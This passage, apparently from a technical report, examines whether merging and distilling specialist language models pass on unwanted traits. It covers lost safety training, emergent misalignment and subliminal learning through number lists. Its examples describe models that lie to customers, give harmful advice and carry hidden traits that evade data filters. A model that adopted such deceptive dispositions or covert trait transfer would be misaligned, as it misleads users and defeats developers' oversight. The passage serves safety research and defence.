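λ₁(start + τ₁) + … + λₙ(start + τₙ) = start + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ

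Now take four specialists and give each a share of one quarter. A real model has billions of weights, but three are enough to show what can happen:

| Change made by | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker specialist | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Mathematics specialist | 0 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Coding specialist | 0 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Safety specialist | 0 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Merged model | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |

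Averaging keeps a quarter of the poker specialist's change to the first weight, all of its change to the second and none of its change to the third. The amount kept depends on how the other specialists changed the same weight.

Even where exactly a quarter survives, the behaviour need not shrink to a quarter. Suppose a model can answer a customer with either a lie or the truth. It computes a score for each, and if d is the lie's score minus the truth's,

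chance of lying = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Say the poker specialist's training raises d by 8, and a quarter of the weight change raises it by 2. (Real networks follow such proportions only roughly.)

| Starting model | Before training | Poker specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely lies (d = −6) | 0.2% | 88% | 1.8% |
| Often lies (d = −1) | 27% | 99.9% | 73% |

The merged model keeps less than 2% of the increase in the first case and 63% in the second, so a small share is much safer when the starting model is firmly honest.

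Task vectors also differ in size. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) reports merging two specialists based on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, one trained to recognise harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. Refusal survived under all four merging methods, while recognition was largely lost. The refusal task vector was four to five times larger in each layer. A specialist whose weights changed a lot in training can therefore dominate a merge that appears balanced.

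### Choosing the shares

Cohere chose each expert's share of the merge by manual search. If a merged model lagged in some domain, the company raised that expert's share. It also tried small changes to the best set of shares so far. Raising a share usually helped the expert's own domain, but the damage to other domains was hard to predict. Computing a merge takes very few resources, but evaluating one takes many, because some 500 metrics informed the choice of the final model.

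The company also built merges with one expert left out, to find experts that were harming the others. It then gave each expert a little training data from other domains to keep them compatible, which mattered more than maximizing each expert's score.

Merging lowered the experts' performance by only 1.8% on average, with code preserved least well. This figure is not comparable with the result of Ma and colleagues, whose averaged model kept only a third of the specialists' gains, because it measures the loss as a share of the experts' total scores. If training raises an expert's score from 80 to 84 and the merged model scores 82.5, the merged model has lost 1.8% of the expert's score but 37.5% of its gain. A small average drop in total scores can therefore hide a much larger loss of what the experts had just learned, including both skills and unwanted habits.

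A few steps of light SFT after merging brought many metrics back to the experts' level or above it. In the final round, which Cohere calls polishing, the model first generated four answers to each prompt and was trained on the one that a reward model ranked highest. Cohere then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on preference pairs. In blind comparisons with GPT-4o by human judges, polishing raised the merged model's win rate from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts and from 30.0% to 46.8% on coding prompts.

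Polishing also had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully, so the finished model's safety scores are weak evidence of what merging alone preserved. Like DeepSeek's mixed stage, polishing could weaken a competitive disposition if the grading is sound.

### When a merge loses its safety training

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, showed that merging models can pass on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. They combined general models that usually refuse harmful requests with specialists that refuse less often, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sent each merged model 1,733 harmful prompts and counted the safe responses.

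The table shows their results with TIES, a merging method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down. The team chose the shares in three ways: by hand for the best accuracy, by an automatic search using only questions from the specialists' domains, and by the same search with safety questions added. All figures are percentages of safe responses.

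| Models merged | Before merging | By hand | Domain questions only | Safety questions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH (science) | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM (biomedicine) | 97.9, 48.3 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

Optimizing the merge for expertise alone produced the least safe model every time. In the first and last rows, the merged model was less safe than any of the models that went into it, so a developer cannot assume that a merged model's safety will fall within the range of the models it combines.

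Hammoud and colleagues made the safety questions by having an uncensored model write harmful requests, and collected refusals from the models they were about to merge. They then searched for shares that reproduced both the refusals and the specialists' answers. In the Llama 3 merge, adding the safety questions to the search raised safety by 16 points, and biomedical accuracy rose slightly, from 73.2% to 73.6%. In the merge of three models, the search with safety questions did no better than choosing the shares by hand, although another merging method reached 81.1%.

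The remedy works only if at least one of the merged models already behaves well, and it protects only the behavior that the added questions test. For a competitive specialist, a developer would have to add questions where lying would be advantageous and pair them with honest answers. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), later studies confirmed that merging can sharply increase harmful responses in the worst cases, and several other remedies have followed.

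### Adding an alignment vector

One of these remedies, MergeAlign, treats safety as another task vector. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduces it with specialists in medicine and finance, both built on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. The alignment vector is the difference between that pretrained model and Meta's own instruction-tuned version, which refuses harmful requests reliably:

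merged weights = pretrained weights + domain vector + alignment vector

The merge adds both vectors at full weight, which worked better than smaller weights. The table gives the average score on each domain's benchmarks and the percentage of safe responses on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | Domain score | Safe, red-team prompts | Safe, BeaverTails prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine specialist | 61.4 | 29.7 | 67.8 |
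| Medicine with alignment vector | 61.3 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| Finance specialist | 74.5 | 53.0 | 79.7 |
| Finance with alignment vector | 74.1 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 58.1 (medicine), 70.8 (finance) | 98.8 | 99.3 |

Safety rose almost to the level of Meta's model, while performance in each domain fell by less than half a point. Two standard preference-training methods improved the same specialists' safety much less.

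However, these specialists were an easy case. The pretrained model they came from gave safe responses to only 22.6% of the red-team prompts and 70.9% of the BeaverTails prompts. The specialists had mostly never learned to refuse, so the alignment vector added a behavior they lacked. A specialist that had learned to deceive would be harder to correct, because the alignment vector would have to outweigh a change in the opposite direction. At full strength, that change would also be undiluted.

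The method also failed on mathematics. With Qwen2.5 models, it made a mathematics specialist less safe and worse at mathematics, although it made a coding specialist safer with little loss of performance. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* suggests that core reasoning is very sensitive to changes in the weights, which is discouraging for a developer who wants a self-play specialist for its reasoning.

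### How quickly a bad trait fades

The best evidence on dilution comes from models with emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used checkpoints that other researchers had trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. These checkpoints also give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical checkpoint either with a harmless model or with the financial checkpoint, and measured how much of the broad misalignment remained:

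| Medical checkpoint's share | 90% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

(With a harmless partner, the figures are relative to the original checkpoint. With a misaligned one, they are relative to the weighted average of the two.)

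When a model with the trait is merged with a harmless one, the trait fades much faster than the model's share of the merge does, as in the example of the model that rarely lies. If four specialists were merged in equal shares and only one had such a trait, it would probably be undetectable. But when both models in a merge have the trait, it survives almost intact, even though they learned it from different data.

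This matters for a two-round process like Command A's. The second merge averages only the experts' changes since the first merge, so it does not dilute a trait that survived the first.

Merging preserves more of the narrow behaviour than of the broad misalignment. When the Qwen medical checkpoint had a 60% share, the merged model kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà warn that a developer who tests only for broad misalignment may find none and miss the remaining harm. Similarly, a merged poker specialist might stop lying to customers but still lie in any task that resembles the games it trained on.

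Some traits also survive dilution better than others. When Zhou and Rodolà diluted the Qwen checkpoints with random weight changes, the medical one kept 38% of its broad misalignment and the financial one kept 87%. All their merges used LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that are trained while the original model stays fixed. Merging complete models could give different results.

### Training time and merging method

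Developers usually stop training a specialist when its error on held-out data is lowest. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested whether this is also the best moment for merging. They trained specialists in mathematics, coding, instruction following, multilingual use and safety from small Qwen3.5 models, and saved checkpoints at between a quarter of the usual training time and five times as much. They then merged all five specialists and measured how often the result refused harmful requests. These are the refusal rates for the 4-billion-parameter model:

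| Merging method | Usual training time | 3 times as long | 5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Adding task vectors | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| TIES after random dropping (DARE) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |

The same safety specialist thus had a strong or weak influence depending on the merging method. Plain averaging also lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy in the other domains when the specialists had trained for five times as long, whereas TIES generally did better with overtrained specialists. Kozodoi and colleagues' explanation is that overtraining adds noise to the weights, which TIES removes and averaging keeps. The pattern for safety is less regular than they suggest, since refusal under TIES fell from 36.0% to 16.5% in the 2-billion-parameter model when training lasted three times as long.

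Developers want refusal, but the merging arithmetic works the same way on traits they don't want, so a method that keeps more of the safety specialist could also keep more of a competitive one. It is unclear whether TIES would do so, because Zhou and Rodolà found that methods of this type destroyed the most misalignment, both narrow and broad, and somewhat more of the broad.

A self-play specialist would train with reinforcement learning, which can change the weights in a different pattern. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined three agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. Training had changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, compared with 46.2% of the tool-use agent's and 54.3% of the long-memory agent's. Many of these weights had changed in only one agent, like the first weight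 in the poker example. When the team shrank an agent's unique changes to a third of their size, as averaging three models does, the agent's performance in its own domain dropped sharply.

Their solution is to average the weights that several agents changed and keep changes made by only one agent at full size or larger. In the poker example, the first weight would then change by at least 0.40 instead of 0.10. This recovers skill, but if a competitive disposition depends on the same unique changes, averaging no longer weakens it. The benefit may also be limited to agents with different training histories. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that specialists trained with one LoRA recipe all change the same weights, which leaves few unique changes to protect.

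### Merging first and distilling afterwards

Merging and distillation can also work in sequence. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merged five specialists in image-related tasks with equal shares, then used the merged model as the student in a short run of MOPD with the same specialists as teachers. All five descend from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles both images and text. The scores are averages over 19 benchmarks:

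| Student's starting point | Before MOPD | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Fine-tuned on all domains together | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Best single specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Equal merge of five specialists | 67.6 | 69.8 |

A model that matched the best specialist in every domain would average 70.9. Merging alone closes 74% of the gap between the original model and that score, and merging and MOPD together close 92%. The original model needed 200 updates to reach 67.7, about where the merged model began. Searching for better shares raised the score before MOPD but made almost no difference after it. Merging may work less well for text, since Chang and colleagues cite a study of text specialists in which an equal merge closed less than half of the gap.

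The second step, MOPD, could restore a competitive disposition that merging had weakened. MOPD trains the student hardest where it differs from the teacher, so scores rose most on the benchmarks where the teacher was furthest ahead of the merged student. If merging had almost removed a specialist's habit of lying, the student would still differ from that specialist on prompts where the habit shows, and MOPD would train it back towards lying on those prompts. A developer could avoid this by leaving the competitive specialist out of the second step, but the student would then not regain any of that specialist's skills that merging had lost. The team tested only capabilities, so it is unknown whether such a habit would return.

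### A competitive specialist in a merge

These results suggest that merging can weaken a competitive disposition, as long as only one specialist has it, that specialist's share of the merge and its task vector are small, and the starting model is honest. But none of the studies merged a specialist trained by self-play or tested a merged model for lying outside a contest. The misaligned checkpoints had learned from examples of bad advice, and a habit that reinforcement learning has rewarded over many games may not fade at the same rate.

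It is also not known whether the disposition would fade faster than the skill. If both disappeared together, merging would keep the disposition out of the generalist only by losing the specialist's skill as well. The evidence from misaligned models is mixed, since the broad behaviour faded first but the behaviour that training had targeted faded too.

The game-trained and mathematics-trained *SPIRAL* models would suit a direct test. A tester could merge each of them with the same harmless specialists, so that the *SPIRAL* model makes up 10%, 25% or 50% of the merge. The tester could then measure how well each merged model reasons and how often it tells simple lies. Cohere already builds merges with one expert left out, which gives it a control model for every expert. A developer that does this would only need to add questions about honesty to its metrics.

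## The number-list experiments: traits passed through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a language model can acquire a preference, or even broadly bad behaviour, from lists of numbers that another model wrote. This effect, called subliminal learning, is the main reason to doubt that a developer can give a student a competitive specialist's mathematical skill without its dishonesty by keeping only the specialist's mathematics answers and checking each one for lies.

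### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues gave a model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls, then had it continue number sequences. They kept only replies in a strict format, such as "285, 574, 384", to exclude any words. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction, and asked it in many different ways for its favourite animal.

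The student named owls much more often than the original model did. The same happened with other animals and with trees. As a control, the team fine-tuned another copy on lists that the model had written without any instruction. This comparison separates the effect of the teacher's preference from the effect of training on numbers.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher that preferred cats, and collected 2,000 answers from each model. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers and the control in 2.9%. The student chose them in 91.1%, about as often as the teacher (90.1%).

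Cloud and colleagues checked whether the lists contained hints about the animal. They asked other language models to classify the lists, put many lists into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

The strength of the effect depends on the kind of text, however. Li and colleagues had the cat-loving teacher respond to different prompts and trained students on the responses. The student trained on number lists chose cats 90.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for responses to random gibberish, 34.3% for responses to medical questions, and 3.2% without the bias. A specialist's answers in mathematics or coding are probably more like the medical answers than like random numbers, so the number-list results may overstate the risk in a real pipeline, although even the medical answers raised the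 rate more than tenfold.

### Misaligned teachers

Cloud and colleagues then replaced the owl-loving teacher with a misaligned one trained on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the filtered lists still became misaligned.

A more realistic experiment used the teacher's written reasoning on mathematics problems. The team kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the paper published in Nature in 2026, reports the same effect for teachers that write code.

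The reasoning experiment most closely matches how developers use specialists, since DeepSeek and Zhipu AI also select answers by correctness. It is weaker evidence of a purely hidden signal, because a filter can miss a faint hint in written reasoning. This hardly matters to a developer, whose own filter would miss the same hint.

These teachers all acquired their traits from an instruction or from fine-tuning on examples, not from competing. A trait that reinforcement learning has rewarded might pass to a student differently. Separate experiments with a chess-playing agent test whether cheating can pass through number lists.

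### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher slightly. If the student then takes one small step of gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce an error) towards the teacher's output on some input, that step does not move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is.

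A short derivation shows why. Write Δ for the change in the teacher's weights. For a given input, let J be the table that lists how strongly each output responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce half the squared difference,

student's step ≈ η JᵀJΔ

Δ · (student's step) ≈ η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

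The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the total is positive, the student's step and the teacher's change point in broadly the same direction. The total cannot be negative, because it is a square times a positive number. It is zero only when the teacher's change has no effect on the teacher's output for that input.

A linear model with two weights makes this concrete. Its output is the first weight times the first input number, plus the second weight times the second input number. The teacher starts at (0, 0) and moves by (1, 2), and the step size is 0.1:

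| Student's start | Input | Teacher's output | Student's output | Student's step | Product with (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 |

In the first row, the student moves in the same direction as the teacher. In the second, the teacher's two changes cancel out, so the student has nothing to learn. The third row shows why the shared start matters. A student that starts from a different point still learns to match the teacher's output, but its step goes against what the teacher learned.

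### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the teacher's whole change, so a student can move with the teacher while a particular trait weakens. Suppose the strength of a trait is the second weight minus the first. The teacher's move to (1, 2) strengthens the trait by 1, but a student that trains only on the input (1, 0) eventually reaches (1, 0), which weakens the trait by 1. If the teacher's change came entirely from a single step of training in the trait, a student that moves with the teacher does gain the trait. But a specialist's weights change for many reasons, and its disposition may account for only a small part of the change.

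Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested a case like this with small networks that recognised images of handwritten digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. A student that started from the same network as the teacher then copied the teacher's outputs for digits only. In a very narrow network, the student made the clothing error 41% as often as the teacher. The error transferred less in wider networks and almost not at all in two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, but 95% of it transferred in a network built from quantum circuits. So a student doesn't always pick up a trait from one domain by copying the teacher's outputs in another, even when both started from the same network.

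The theorem also covers only the first step, because after that the student's weights are no longer the shared starting weights. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested later steps in a small digit-recognition network, following an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained to recognise digits. The student was trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, never on digits. It recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

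During this training, 78% of the student's steps pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, but these small effects added up over many steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component in that direction from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

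For a large language model trained over thousands of steps, the theorem explains why a trait can pass through unrelated data, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will. Transfer also depends on how far the teacher has moved from the shared start. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with spare outputs, the student's performance rose as the teacher moved away, then fell once the teacher had moved very far.

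### Teachers and students from different models

If the shared start is essential, a student built from a different model should not pick up the teacher's traits. Cloud and colleagues found that lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preference to a student based on Qwen2.5, and that transfer between different GPT models was unreliable. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The condition in the Nature abstract is slightly looser, in that the base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

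Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, showed that small networks need to share much less. They used the digit experiment with spare outputs, but gave the student new random weights in its inner layers. The student still learned to recognise digits if it had enough spare outputs. Transfer even worked when the student had one layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network.

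The student did need compatible output layers, the final layers that turn a network's internal representation into its answers. With a new random output layer for the digits, accuracy stayed at chance. This makes sense because the student's training never changes that layer, so even a student with the same internal representation as the teacher couldn't turn it into the right digits. With a new random layer for the spare outputs, transfer was much weaker. Li and colleagues got only 9.5% accuracy from a student with a different start from the teacher, compared with 75.2% from one with the same start, probably because the first student's output layers differed as well.

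Brockers and colleagues didn't test language models, which use a single output layer to produce every word and number. They expect a similar rule to hold for them. If it does, models from the same family might be able to pass traits to each other.

The most thorough test in language models is by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small pretrained models whose developers had released versions with different starting weights or training data. Teachers preferred a certain animal and wrote number lists, as before. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control model, and the median gain among those students in percentage points:

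| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M:** everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B:** everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Pythia and OLMo** (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

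A shared start is therefore not necessary, but transfer is far stronger within one model. The weak effects between models also help explain the earlier failures, since Cloud and colleagues ran as few as five students per pair of models and could easily have missed a gain of one or two points. Gains between models were occasionally large, reaching 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither property. However, the largest gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

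Tang and colleagues found a different pattern when they used on-policy distillation on ordinary text, with the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Teachers based on the student's own model had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of them the teacher based on a different model influenced the student more than a teacher based on the student's own model did.

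Part of the explanation is that this signal is less hidden. Even when the text never mentions a bear, the teacher gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability at many points, and the student learns to do the same. Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison in a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. When teacher and student came from the same model, transfer dropped sharply but did not disappear. There was almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, so the hidden part of the signal may still depend on a shared origin.

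Traits can also pass between models through the choice of data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that starts with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers and keeps the pairs where an instruction such as "be sycophantic" would most increase a model's preference for the better answer. The paper reports that training on these pairs made several unrelated models more sycophantic or misaligned than training on a random selection did. A competitive specialist might therefore influence the generalist just by helping to choose its training data.

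### One steering vector

The theorem doesn't explain how a preference for owls gets into a list of numbers. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, each supported by experiments.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the effect comes from a single steering vector. While a model processes text, each layer produces long rows of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. A steering vector is a fixed row of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. To get one for a love of cats, Blank and colleagues took the average difference between the model's activations with the instruction "You love cats" and its activations with a neutral instruction.

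The team then removed this vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote number lists, but left the instruction in place. Students trained on these lists hardly acquired the preference. When the team instead dropped the instruction and added the vector, the students acquired the preference. Training also shifted the students' activations in nearly the same direction as the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

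On this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A filter removes the talk of cats but not the changed numbers. The student learns the vector because it helps to predict the numbers, and so picks up the love of cats too. In a different model, the same numbers would not correspond to the same vector. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting lists written by Qwen.

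The account also predicts which traits will pass. Of 16 animals, students tended to learn to prefer those whose vectors strongly changed Qwen's answers. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the answers, and students did not learn to prefer those animals. A developer could try a similar test on a competitive specialist by computing the average difference between its activations and those of the starting checkpoint, adding that difference to the starting checkpoint's activations, and checking whether the model lies more often.

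However, adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model reproduced only part of the preference. Blank and colleagues also found that traits passed only when the student trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) with an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M while training all the weights with the simplest optimiser, so developers who train all of a model's weights can't assume they will avoid it.

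In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its bias through a steering vector instead of an instruction, and found that the vector itself passed to the student in the same layers. This method transferred complex biases several words long, which suggests that the effect is not limited to a favourite animal.

### A few telling tokens

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) attributes the transfer to divergence tokens in the data, the rare points where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. After "285, 574," for instance, a cat-loving teacher might continue with 384 and an owl-loving one with 912. Excluding these tokens from the student's training removed most of the transfer, although they make up only about 5% of all tokens, according to Brockers and colleagues.

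*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) supports this with a measurement. For each list, the researchers compared how likely each token was under a biased instruction and under a neutral one. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference when the trait was a preference for owls and 71% when it was malicious behaviour.

A few tokens don't account for the whole effect, though. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the researchers left out from each example the first token where the teacher differed from the original model. With 10,000 examples, this cut the student's trait score from 2.0 to 1.1, but with 60,000 the score fell only from 8.5 to 7.1. They removed only one such token per example, so later ones may have carried the rest. Still, a filter that removes most of the signal from a small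 dataset may leave much of it in a large one.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping how often each number appeared overall but removing any connection to the other numbers or the prompt. In Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, which means much of the signal was that the teacher wrote some numbers more often than usual. In OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the importance of order seems to vary between models.

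In a preliminary experiment in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used random numbers and no teacher. They estimated how training on each number would change a model's favourite animal, then trained a new copy without the numbers estimated to push it away from elephants. The copy came to prefer elephants. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models trained by the same recipe from different random starts.

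### Accidental connections in the weights

Those differences suggest that the link between an animal and a number isn't based on meaning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this idea in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaning links cats to certain numbers (cats have nine lives, so a cat lover might write more nines), noise should blur the link and weaken the transfer. If the links are accidents of the weights, noise should create more of them and strengthen the transfer. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama-3.1-8B.

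This fits the importance of a shared origin, since two copies of one model have the same accidental connections. Hadley and Gultepe go further and compare the teacher to a random network, in which similar traits, such as loving lions and loving tigers, need not produce similar lists. The results in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) don't fit this stronger version well. Zhao and Zhong measured how training on one teacher's lists changed the student's preferences for 30 related traits, such as 30 colours. Similar traits tended to shift the teacher's choice of numbers in similar ways, and students often acquired a neighbouring trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald increased the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Across all settings, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases. The connections may be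 accidental, but they seem to preserve some of the similarity between traits.

Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. When the teacher's bias came from a steering vector, the student learned that vector. When the bias came from an instruction, the student's activations did not match the corresponding vector, and a steering vector trained directly on the lists failed to reproduce the preference. Hadley and Gultepe took their vectors from prompts like "Tell me about cats" rather than from the instruction itself, which could explain the missing match but not why the trained vector failed.

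Otherwise, the three accounts are mostly compatible. Accidental connections could explain why a trait affects the numbers, divergence tokens could explain where the effect shows up, and a steering vector could explain what the student learns from it.

### Specialists from one checkpoint

Developers who combine specialists usually create the conditions under which number lists pass on traits most strongly. MOPD works best with same-origin teachers, and the specialists for DeepSeek-V3.2 share a base checkpoint. Specialists trained with reinforcement learning may fit the theorem's assumptions especially well, since Huang and colleagues found that the weights of such teachers stay closer to the shared starting point than those of teachers trained with SFT.

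The risk is clearest for off-policy distillation, the method used in the number-list experiments. A developer could reduce it by using a competitive specialist that descends from a different model. That would be a poor choice in on-policy distillation, where Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a different origin, and Ma and colleagues' student lost mathematical ability when its teacher was an outside model. Checkpoint merging copies the specialist's weight changes directly, so a trait can reach the generalist without any training data.

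A real pipeline also differs from these experiments in ways that could weaken the effect. Each student in the owl experiment learned from a single biased teacher, whereas a generalist learns from several specialists, most of which would not have the trait. Later reinforcement learning could also change the generalist's behaviour again. Paraphrasing the specialist's answers is a possible defence, since *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses the transfer.

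Checking the specialist's answers can't rule out a hidden trait, so the developer has to test the generalist itself. Zhao and Zhong's results suggest that this test should be broad. A specialist that learned to bluff might produce a student that seldom bluffs but is more evasive or manipulative, just as the emerald teacher produced a student that preferred green.

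## Misaligned teachers under three kinds of distillation

Most of the number-list experiments used SFT on a teacher's text. Developers also distil from a teacher's token probabilities, or use on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text it wrote itself instead of the teacher's. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared all three methods using the same misaligned teachers. All three passed misalignment on to the student, and SFT passed on the least.

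### Emergent misalignment

The teachers in this study became misaligned through an effect first seen in models that write code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the questions they asked it on topics unrelated to code. For example, when a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

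Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. By that reasoning, training on poker bluffs should do less damage than training on invented product features, though it may still do some. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested the models trained on requested insecure code, putting the test questions in a similar classroom setting. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

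### Making the teacher and choosing the prompts

Askin and colleagues built a grid of three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). Each of the 12 cells has 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, and every prompt comes with a good answer and a bad one. In a medical advice example, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks about just stopping. The good answer refers the user back to the doctor who prescribed it, while the bad one congratulates the user and says to stop. In a finance summary example, the source text warns against holding only your employer's shares, and the bad answer summarises it as praising the practice.

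The team made each teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on the bad answers from a single cell. The student started as the original chat model, so teacher and student were same-origin. Number lists pass on traits most strongly when this is the case.

Distillation then used 240 everyday prompts on 29 topics, from parenting to travel. For SFT and off-policy distillation, the teacher wrote five answers to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether the answer was safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. The team kept only answers that scored at least 60 on both.

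In the final tests, an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The calculation excluded refusals. On 400 answers that a person also labelled, the judge's labels matched the person's 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the task.

These prompts hide the trait less well than number lists do. They cover the same four tasks as the tests, and their topics include health, finance and sports. And an answer that scores 65 for alignment could still be slightly reckless.

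### How much passed through each channel

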